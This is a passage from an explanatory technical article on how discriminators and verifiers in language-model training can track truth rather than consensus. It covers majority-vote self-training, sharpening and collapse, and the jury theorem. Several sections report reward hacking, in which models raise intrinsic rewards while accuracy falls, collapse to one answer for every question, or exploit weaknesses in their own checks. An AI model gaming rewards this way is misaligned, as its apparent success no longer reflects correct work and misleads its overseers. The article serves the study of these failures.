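# How a discriminator can track truth rather than consensus: outside evidence, formal verification and real-world data

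## What does it mean for a discriminator to track truth?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. Developers then train it further on its own answers. The model being trained, called the generator, answers a question, and a discriminator judges the answer. The discriminator may be a second model, the same model with a different prompt, or an ordinary program that compares the answer with a key. A discriminator that only accepts or rejects answers is usually called a verifier. Training turns the judgment into a number, called the reward, and makes high-reward answers more probable.

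A discriminator tracks truth if its verdicts depend on whether a claim is true, not just on whether the models agree on it. Tracking truth is easy to confuse with tracking consensus, because capable models mostly agree on things that are true. But a discriminator with no information beyond the generator's may share the generator's mistakes, and training then rewards those mistakes.

### Training by verdicts

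The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It switches at random at first, but over many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself.

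The thermostat's reward depends on the actual temperature. Language models are rarely trained on a reward tied so directly to the facts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the discriminator is a reward model trained to predict their preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program judges the answers, for instance by comparing the last number in a solution with an answer key.

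*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) breaks one round of a common training method into four steps. The generator samples several answers to the same prompt. The discriminator scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Then it adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely. If the discriminator accepts three of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average is 0.375, and the rescaled scores are +1.29 for each accepted answer and −0.77 for each rejected one. Whether an answer is true affects this calculation only through the discriminator's verdict, so the scores would be the same if all three accepted answers were false.

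Most recipes add a brake. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake.

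### Why judging can be easier than answering

Solving a large Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished one takes only a pass over the rows, columns and boxes. Researchers call this asymmetry the generation-verification gap, and it is the main reason to hope that a model could usefully judge its own work. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds. Sudoku has a computational gap. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. An aesthetic gap is the difference between writing good prose and recognising it.

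Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurement. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of generator $f$ against the correct answers. A verifier $g$ now rates the generator's answers, and the experimenter keeps only the well-rated ones, or gives them more weight. The gap is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f),$$

where $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's rating and $w$ turns ratings into weights. If $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap shows how much that model can gain from its own judgement alone.

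On four-by-four Sudokus, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 percentage points by filtering its own attempts, while the three smaller versions gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions, no model gained as much as one point, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact in training or it hasn't, so asking it a second time adds little. On grade-school mathematics, repeated self-improvement reduced the gain from filtering to nearly zero within two or three rounds.

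Newer work by Davidson and colleagues seems to contradict the trivia result. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. Real facts with patchy coverage showed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time when asked about basketball games from 2013, but when it was shown scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

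The results most likely differ because the two experiments pose different tasks, though their models are also a generation or more apart. Davidson and colleagues supplied the true score and a corrupted one. Song and colleagues had each model sort through its own answers, as in self-training, where the wrong candidates are ones the model already found plausible. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-[In]Correct*, tested this directly by having models sample several answers and then choose the best. In 54 of 56 tests, the choice was not significantly better than a random pick from the same answers. The most advanced model tested was GPT-4-turbo, and the stronger models did somewhat better, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

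More recent evidence points to shared errors, though. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how often six verifiers accepted wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models', even after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how readily verifiers in general accepted each generator's mistakes. Using a different company's model only partly solves the problem. Davidson and colleagues found that when OpenAI's and Google's models each exceeded 90% accuracy on stock-market closing prices, their remaining errors coincided at more than twice the rate expected by chance.

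### Real samples and self-judgement

The best-known pairing of a generator with a discriminator is the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator turns random noise into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of those images and real ones from a training set, and estimates the probability that each is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

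Creswell, White and colleagues (2017) stress in *Generative Adversarial Networks* that the generator never has direct access to the real images, while the discriminator receives both real and generated ones. The training procedure also has the right label for every image, because each image's source is recorded. That label is outside evidence, meaning information, or the result of a check, that the generator and discriminator do not produce themselves.

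The mathematics shows the evidence at work. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is how often image $x$ occurs in the real data and $p_g$ how often the generator produces it. If the generator makes some image three times as often as it really occurs, the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.25, and training pushes the generator away from it. The pressure stops only when the two distributions match and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Without the real samples there is no $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ in the formula and nothing to push towards. A language model that judges its own answers from memory is in that position.

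Real data can still be false. A network of this kind trained on newspapers full of false stories would learn to produce false stories, because it matches its data.

Using one model as both policy and critic is not the problem either. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a single language model, with one set of weights, in both roles. The critic received two answers to the same question, one from the policy and one from an expert, and was rewarded for picking out the expert's. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the method beat the best verifier-free alternative by 13.7 percentage points and came close to the results of training with a verifier. The expert answers supplied the outside evidence, but they also limited the method, because a critic trained this way learns to favour whatever experts write, including their mistakes.

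### The Consensus Game

A method meant to make language models more truthful is a clear example of judging without outside evidence. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a language model often contradicts itself. It may give an answer, then reject that same answer when asked whether it is correct. The method uses a game to reconcile the two responses.

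Take the question of which city Barack Obama was born in, with Honolulu and Nairobi among the candidates. A fair coin first sets a hidden value $v$ to "correct" or "incorrect". The generator learns $v$ and picks a city. The discriminator receives only the city and must guess $v$. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so each has the expected payoff

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{y} \pi_G(y \mid v)\,\pi_D(v \mid y),$$

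where $y$ runs over the cities and $\pi_G$ and $\pi_D$ are the two players' policies.

Suppose the question is where Obama was born. If the generator picks Honolulu for "correct" and Nairobi for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the cities the same way, the payoff is ½(1 + 1) = 1, the maximum. The payoff is also 1 if both players treat Nairobi as correct and Honolulu as incorrect, because the formula depends on whether the players agree and doesn't include Obama's actual birthplace. Each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

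Jacob and colleagues added a penalty to address this problem. Each player loses $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and its initial policy, which comes from the language model's own probabilities. Suppose the model starts with 90% on Honolulu and 10% on Nairobi when prompted for a correct answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value in the experiments. In the "correct" branch of the game, a generator that always picks Honolulu incurs a penalty of about 0.01, and one that always picks Nairobi incurs 0.23, so the true convention scores higher. If the model instead starts with 90% on Nairobi, the penalties are swapped and the false convention scores higher by the same margin. The penalty rules out absurd equilibria only to the extent that the model was right to begin with. The method's guarantee also depends on the starting point, since it keeps each player's average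 policy within a distance of roughly $1/\lambda$ of its initial policy.

The method re-ranks candidate answers without changing any weights. It raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a set of hard school science questions to 58.3%, against 47.3% for ordinary ranking and 56.0% for a model nine times its size. Reconciling two noisy readings of the same model, its generator and its discriminator, can therefore recover knowledge that either reading alone misses. But on a 200-question test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter model's discriminator alone scored 69.2%, its generator about 60%, and the reconciled answer 61.1%, so reconciling them lost most of the discriminator's advantage. Holding the discriminator close to its starting policy and letting the generator move freely raised the score to 70.6%, but choosing that setting requires knowing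 which of the two is more reliable.

### Tracking, with the consensus held fixed

Call the answer on which the generator's samples, or several models, agree most the consensus. The definition of tracking then compares only claims that have the same standing with the consensus. Among claims that the consensus endorses, the discriminator must accept the true ones more often than the false ones, and likewise among claims that the consensus rejects. In symbols, for each consensus verdict $c$,

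$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true}, c) > P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false}, c).$$

Suppose the consensus endorses 1,000 claims, 800 of which are true. One discriminator copies the consensus. Another uses outside evidence and is right 75% of the time on every kind of claim, including those the consensus gets wrong.

| | Copies the consensus | Uses outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (of 800) | 800 | 600 |
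| False claims caught (of 200) | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 80% | 92% |

The copier is more accurate but useless as a check. It gives the same verdict on all 1,000 claims, so it can't help identify the 200 that are false.

Pooling all claims can hide this. If we add 1,000 claims that the consensus rejects, 800 of which are false, the copier accepts 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones over the full 2,000. The discriminator with outside evidence accepts 75% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones. The copier then looks like the better judge of truth, even though it adds nothing to the consensus.

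For training, the difference matters most on questions that the consensus gets wrong. Rad and colleagues show in a simplified model that accuracy rises if the discriminator accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, stays the same if the rates are equal, and falls if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. When most samples share a wrong answer, the copier accepts that answer and rejects the rare right one, so training makes the model worse on that question. This is how majority-vote rewards can end in collapse. The discriminator with outside evidence still improves the model on such questions, because it accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones.

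For one best guess per claim, the consensus is still better than a single check of this quality. The check rejects 200 true claims along with the 150 false ones, so a claim it rejects is still more likely true than false. Adding a second copy of the consensus would catch none of the false claims, but adding a second check of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, would help. Both checks would reject roughly 163 claims, of which about 113 would be false.

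The example depends heavily on the words "on every kind of claim". Real evidence is good on some claims and poor on others, and a verifier that errs systematically (verifier bias) can draw the generator towards whatever it wrongly accepts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, therefore ask that a verifier's acceptances track the truth, and also that the verifier take far fewer resources to run than generating a candidate does and remain reliable when a generator trains against it.

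Several kinds of outside evidence might meet these demands, each for a different range of claims. The simplest is a gold label, a reference answer taken as correct because it comes from a trusted source outside the models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts today's verifiers into programs that compare an answer with a reference, programs that execute the answer, and language models that judge it against a reference. Retrieved documents can provide evidence on questions that have no gold label. A proof checker tests every step of a formal argument, and program tests check whether code does what it should. For claims about the world, the evidence can be a laboratory measurement or the outcome of an event that the model had to forecast.

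## Why does training on agreement amplify existing answers?

A developer who has plenty of questions but no answer key can train a model by majority vote. The model answers each question several times, and a program finds the most frequent final answer. Every sample with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. ("Majority" is a loose word here. The winning answer only needs more votes than any other, and may have 10% of them.)

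Majority vote is an intrinsic reward, one that depends only on the model's own outputs or confidence. A few lines of algebra show its effect on a single question.

### The odds multiply each round

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from the objective introduced earlier, in which $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. But they measure the penalty from the current policy $\pi_k$, not from the policy before training, so the reference moves with every round. Within a round the reward $r(y)$ of each answer $y$ stays fixed, and the new policy $\pi$ maximises

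$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}.$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That requires $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_k(y))$ to have the same value for every answer, which gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Samples with the majority answer have $r = 1$, so they gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to everything else. If $p_k$ is the majority answer's total probability, its odds follow

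$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

If $\beta = 1$, each fully optimised round multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.72. A majority answer that starts at 40% has odds of 0.67, which rise to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three rounds. Its probability rises to about 64%, 83% and 93%, while a rival answer that started at 30% falls to 3.5%. The calculation is the same if the 40% answer is false and the 30% answer is true. This concentration of probability on answers the model already favoured is called sharpening.

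If the penalty stayed tied to the original model instead of a moving reference, the optimum would multiply the original odds only once, and the answer in the example would stop at 64%. In practice, a fixed reference gives weak protection because penalty coefficients tend to be tiny. Two of the experiments below used 0.001.

He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority answer is the same in every round and each training step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. In place of the second condition, the theorem as stated requires only that the probability rise every round. But the rises could shrink and the probability could stall below 1, so the proof uses the stronger condition. The probability left for other answers then shrinks geometrically. Near the end, it is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round if every round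 reaches its optimum, and it shrinks more slowly otherwise. The final policy keeps the original model's ways of reaching the majority answer, in their original proportions, and drops everything else.

The first assumption is reasonable when each vote uses many samples, because the leading answer gains share each round and stays in the lead. But with eight samples per question, an answer at 35% will often beat one at 40% by chance. He et al. checked the assumptions with 1,024 samples per step on four separate maths problems. The leading answers started with between 7% and 15% of the samples and never changed. After 50 steps, each had more than 98%.

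### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on a full training set of about 17,000 competition maths problems, once with gold labels and once with majority votes, and tested it on three sets of contest problems. Early in training, the model trained on majority votes did as well as or better than the one trained on gold labels. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, and the rewards matched the gold labels less and less. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

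Tuning did not prevent the collapse. The team varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, penalty strength and number of samples across five intrinsic rewards, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Intrinsic reward | What earns a high reward | What went wrong |
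|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

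The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so a reward based on the product of the token probabilities favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that bias, but repeated text is very predictable, so a model can raise its average by repeating itself.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had found a similar rise and fall with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it by majority vote on three problem sets and tested it on contest problems outside them. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. Majority vote worked as well as gold labels for training on 12,000 problems from a standard maths collection and on 919 from past American contests. On the 17,000-problem set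 that He and colleagues later used, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with gold labels, and then fell. Accuracy also collapsed when training on the 12,000 problems continued for more than two passes, so the match with gold labels there depends partly on when training stopped.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks, which a small validation set with gold labels can detect. That should work, but the gold labels reintroduce outside evidence.

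The early improvement may not come mainly from correcting mistakes. He and colleagues trained the small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. They used trajectory-level entropy as the reward, so these runs test sharpening in general rather than majority voting specifically. On 22 of the 25 problems, the model's default answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

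Average accuracy can rise a good deal without any such changes. In the worked example, a model starts out giving the right answer to a question 40% of the time and scatters the rest of its samples over various wrong ones. Its accuracy on that question rises to 93%, though the right answer was already its most common one. Much of the early gain probably comes from questions like this, where training makes a single sample more likely to match the answer a vote would already have given.

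### One answer to every question

Sharpening alone does not explain the fall in accuracy, though. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to every question, it would end up about as accurate on the training questions as a majority vote over the original model's samples, which is usually more accurate than a single sample. The model can do much worse than that vote on those questions only if some majority answers change, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

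The majority answers can change during training because all the questions share one set of weights. The reward for a question depends only on whether the samples agree, so a model can earn the maximum on every question by always giving the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy under the majority-vote reward, and their model learned something close to it. When the model collapsed, its reward and its divergence from the base model both jumped. Afterwards its outputs were essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

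In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on science questions. It improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 every sampled answer was 0, and each earned the full reward. On a question about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength, the model's working reached the correct mass, 68.4 grams. On another, about the top speed of a wheel under friction, the working contained the right expression. The model still gave 0 as its final answer to both, because training had taught it to ignore the result of its working.

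*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reports the same coupling on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions shared one small set of trainable weights, and the answers to most of the questions settled on the same letter.

Wrong labels by themselves do less damage. Rahman and colleagues also replaced some gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even with 70% of the labels corrupted, although Llama models got worse at 50%. These false labels stayed fixed and differed from question to question, so a model that answered 0 every time would have earned almost no reward. Under majority voting, by contrast, the generator can change the label by changing its answers.

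The size of the training set also affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues gave every run 600 steps but varied the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the samples came to agree almost completely, yet accuracy on the contest tests held up, and even rose when nearly all the initial votes were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a small set lets the model adjust to individual problems without changing its general behaviour. The 512-problem run moved about twice as far from the original model as the 32-problem run, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

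### Paying for rare answers

One remedy is to reward the model for spreading its probability over several answers. Hwang and Hwang call any term that does so "exploration" and calculate how strong it must be. Only collapsed policies are stable when exploration is weak, and only policies that spread their probability over many answers are stable when it is strong. In between, both kinds can be stable, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

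In the simplest version, a sample's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and the exploration term pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all $n$ answers. The boundaries for the exploration term's coefficient are then $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$. With ten possible answers and a coefficient below 0.10, almost every starting policy collapses onto the answer that was initially most likely. Above 0.28, every starting policy ends with all ten answers equally likely. Reversing a collapse therefore takes a larger coefficient than preventing one early.

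They also studied adding a bonus for rare answers to the majority-voting reward. A sample whose answer has a share $s$ of the group's votes receives an extra $-c\log s$, where $c$ is the bonus coefficient. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven receives $1 + c\log(8/7)$, and the eighth receives $c\log 8$. The eighth scores higher only if $c\log 7 > 1$, which requires $c$ to exceed 0.514. When all but one of $G$ samples agree, the threshold is $1/\log(G-1)$.

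The bonus's effect also depends on whether it is added before or after the group's rewards are divided by their standard deviation. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the reward for agreeing. A bonus added after the division has to be about three times larger to have the same relative weight.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model settled on one answer within 200 steps for 66% to 79% of the problems where it had not already done so. Adding a bonus of $c = 0.6$ before the division reduced this to at most 2% in all six runs. When the same bonus was added after the division, the range was 62% to 77%.

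| After 200 steps | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample is correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 samples is correct | 56.1% | 71.0% |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but made the model worse at giving one on the first try. First-try accuracy was 35.4% before training, so the bonus erased nearly all of the gain from majority voting. To test whether the extra right answers were usable, Hwang and Hwang had a separate reward model choose the best of 32 fresh samples. Accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the one trained without it. But it was 60.3% for the model before this training, so in this test anyone with such a checker would have done better without the training.

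There is less evidence that a collapse can be reversed. In four runs on the multiple-choice questions, slowly raising the exploration term brought models out of collapse at or very near the predicted strength. The maths experiment tested only prevention, because it included no models that had already collapsed.

None of this helps a model discover which answer is right. Hwang and Hwang prove that, on a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking. Such exploration can keep a second-ranked true answer from being lost, but moving that answer to first place requires a signal that distinguishes the answers, such as a verifier.

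### What a model's own verdicts can tell it

Suppose a chemist has made a new compound, and nobody has measured its boiling point. A language model's guesses depend on its training data, the question and some random numbers. If the data and the question carry no information about the boiling point, the guesses don't either. Even if a thousand samples agreed on 81 °C, their agreement would not be evidence that the compound boils at that temperature.

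The general statement is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let $M$ be the unknown fact, $D$ the data the model learned from, $B$ any background material (including the training questions), and $Y$ anything calculated from these with unrelated random numbers. Then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Votes, confidence scores and verdicts by the same model are all examples of $Y$. Training on them can't give the model facts that were absent from $D$ and $B$.

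The inequality sets a ceiling, but a model may be far below it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. The whole list determines where the 1 is. A reader with time to inspect only $b$ of the $n$ entries learns, on average,

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

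bits about its position. For a list of 1,024 entries the full answer is worth 10 bits, and inspecting half the list yields 5.5. Further inspection adds nothing to the list, yet the reader knows more. Factoring a large number is similar, since the number fixes its factors but finding them takes work.

Majority voting contributes a little to this amplification. Thirty-two samples identify the model's most common answer more reliably than one does, and training stores the result in the weights. Once a single sample gives that answer almost every time, another vote adds almost nothing, which would explain why the gains stop.

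Training can improve a model more when the check on its answers uses a different calculation from the one that produced them. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value and is easier to check than to solve. They had the model judge its own solutions and used its verdicts as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the generator exploited weaknesses in the check. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the small model went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to solving more than 80%.

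He and colleagues group this method with external rewards because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But the verdicts came from the model, so the reward is intrinsic by the definition above. The model needed only the rules of arithmetic, which it already knew well enough to apply. The result is also somewhat fragile, since the base version of the same model learned with one wording of the checking prompt but failed with another.

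### Can a closed loop keep improving?

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) models a sequence of systems, each trained on a mixture of outside data and its predecessor's output. Zenil argues that as the outside share approaches zero, the dynamics become "inevitably degenerative". Because each system learns from a finite sample, outputs gradually lose variety, as happens when developers repeatedly retrain models on synthetic data, and the system's representation of the truth drifts at random.

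The current revision, by Zenil and two co-authors, withdraws the claim in that form. In their simplified model the outside distribution is $P$, the system's distribution in round $t$ is $Q_t$, and outside data make up a share $\alpha_t$ of the next update:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)Q_t.$$

Each round leaves a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of the previous error. If the outside shares $\alpha_t$ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after $t$ rounds is $1/(t+1)$ of what it was at the start, so it shrinks towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains permanently. Whether the error vanishes in the long run depends on the outside influence accumulated over all rounds, provided that each round also uses enough samples to keep random noise small.

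Zenil and colleagues now defend a narrower thesis, that imitating one's own output is not a method of improvement. If a successor $R$ learns to predict text from a model $Q$, its expected loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R),$$

where the entropy $H(Q)$ does not depend on the successor. The loss is lowest when $R = Q$, so a perfect student is an exact copy. This is correct, but majority-vote training is not pure imitation. It does change the model, in a direction that the model's existing preferences determine.

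The revised paper says that improvement requires some criterion other than resemblance to the current model. By that standard, a chess program that learns only by playing itself is not in a closed loop, because the rules decide who wins. Neither is a system that invents its own theorems and submits its proofs to a proof checker. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a matter of degree: the less feedback depends on independent evidence, the more exposed it is to correlated errors and exploitation.

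The Countdown experiment is difficult to reconcile with a strict version of the closed-loop claim. The puzzles came from an existing dataset, but one model produced all the solutions and verdicts, and it kept improving until the run ended. Zenil and colleagues could reply that arithmetic is a fixed criterion, like the rules of chess. That seems fair, but it implies that a loop isn't closed just because the model does its own checking. The more useful test is whether the check can reject an answer the model favours, and is usually right when it does. A model can pass this test on arithmetic it performs reliably, but not on the unmeasured boiling point, because nothing it knows settles the answer. The experiment was also one short run on one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show how long such improvement can last, even where the rules settle every answer.

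## When does agreement still point toward the truth?

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right more often than not, and that they make their mistakes independently. If the voters are also equally accurate, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added.

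With five voters who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right when at least three of them are. The probability of that is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

If five independent voters are each right with probability $p = 0.6$, their majority is right about 68% of the time, and with 101 such voters this rises to about 98%. When voters are more often wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. For $p = 0.4$, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. If four of the five voters copy the fifth, the majority is right exactly as often as the fifth voter alone.

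If a language model has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote over five independent samples raises its accuracy to about 68%. A second model also averages 60%, but it always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly. Its samples always agree, so voting gains nothing. Because both models have the same average accuracy, that figure alone can't show whether voting will help.

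### Witnesses and coherent stories

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. Their agreement can make the story very probable, even though any one report would count for little.

Suppose a theft has ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the thief 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random, so any particular innocent person gets named 8.9% of the time. If $t$ is the chance that a witness names a suspect who is guilty and $f$ the chance of naming the same suspect if innocent, then $n$ independent witnesses who agree change the odds to

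$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^n.$$

Here $t/f$ is 2.25. One report raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 20%, three raise it to 56%, and five to 87%, even though each witness is wrong four times out of five.

Both of Lewis's conditions matter. If the witnesses name people at random, $t/f$ is 1 and five matching reports leave the probability at 10%. If four witnesses repeat what the first one told them, the probability stays at 20%. In *Against Coherence* (2005), the philosopher Erik Olsson made this point against theories that agreement alone could make worthless reports credible.

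Witnesses also have to be credible about the particular claim at issue. Suppose one suspect has such a bad reputation that every witness has a 50% chance of naming him, guilty or not. Five independent accusations are then no evidence against him. Similarly, a popular misconception in the training text can lead language models to give the same wrong answer, so their agreement on it is no evidence that it is true.

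Agreement is the simplest kind of coherence, but witnesses may also report different details that fit together, like the steps in a chain of reasoning. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (*Bayesian Epistemology*, 2003) and Olsson showed that no measure of how well reports fit together always ranks the more probable story higher, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable.

A small example shows why. Two stories have three details each, and each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. The first has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false detail and a 70% chance of being false throughout. The second has a 90% chance of containing exactly two false details. Let $x$ be the chance that a witness reports a false detail, divided by the chance of reporting a true one. Once three witnesses have confirmed all three details, the stories have the probabilities

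$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.2x + 0.7x^3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9x^2}.$$

If the witnesses are twice as likely to report a true detail as a false one, the first story is more probable, at 35% to 31%. If they are ten times as likely, the second is more probable, at 92% to 83%. The ranking depends on how reliable the witnesses are, which nobody can work out from how coherent a story is.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

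The jury theorem requires voters' errors on the same question to be independent, but training also benefits when errors on different questions are independent. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) uses this second kind of independence to explain why majority-vote training often recovers most of the gain from gold labels. In the paper's main experiment, the vote was initially wrong on about two thirds of the questions, so mostly correct labels can't explain the recovery.

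Their unit of analysis is the batch, the set of questions that the algorithm processes before it changes the model's weights. With $B$ questions and $n$ sampled answers to each, the update is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$ is the change in the weights $\theta$ that most quickly makes answer $y_{ij}$ to question $x_i$ more probable. $A_{ij}$ is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that question. The sum of all these terms changes weights that every question shares. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own term caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

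If the majority answer to a question is right, majority vote and gold labels give identical rewards. The two updates therefore differ only through the questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-b)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $b$ is the shrinkage, the part of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, since the model moves in the right direction but less far. The term $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the gold update and is called misdirection because it turns the model in a different direction.

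How large $E_\perp$ grows depends on how vectors add. A hundred steps in random directions take a walker about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction take the walker a hundred. Let $W$ be the number of questions with a wrong majority and $\varepsilon = W/B$ their share. Let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical sizes of one question's misdirected error and of its gold gradient, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between questions of the errors and of the gold gradients. The size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, $R_\perp$, is then given by

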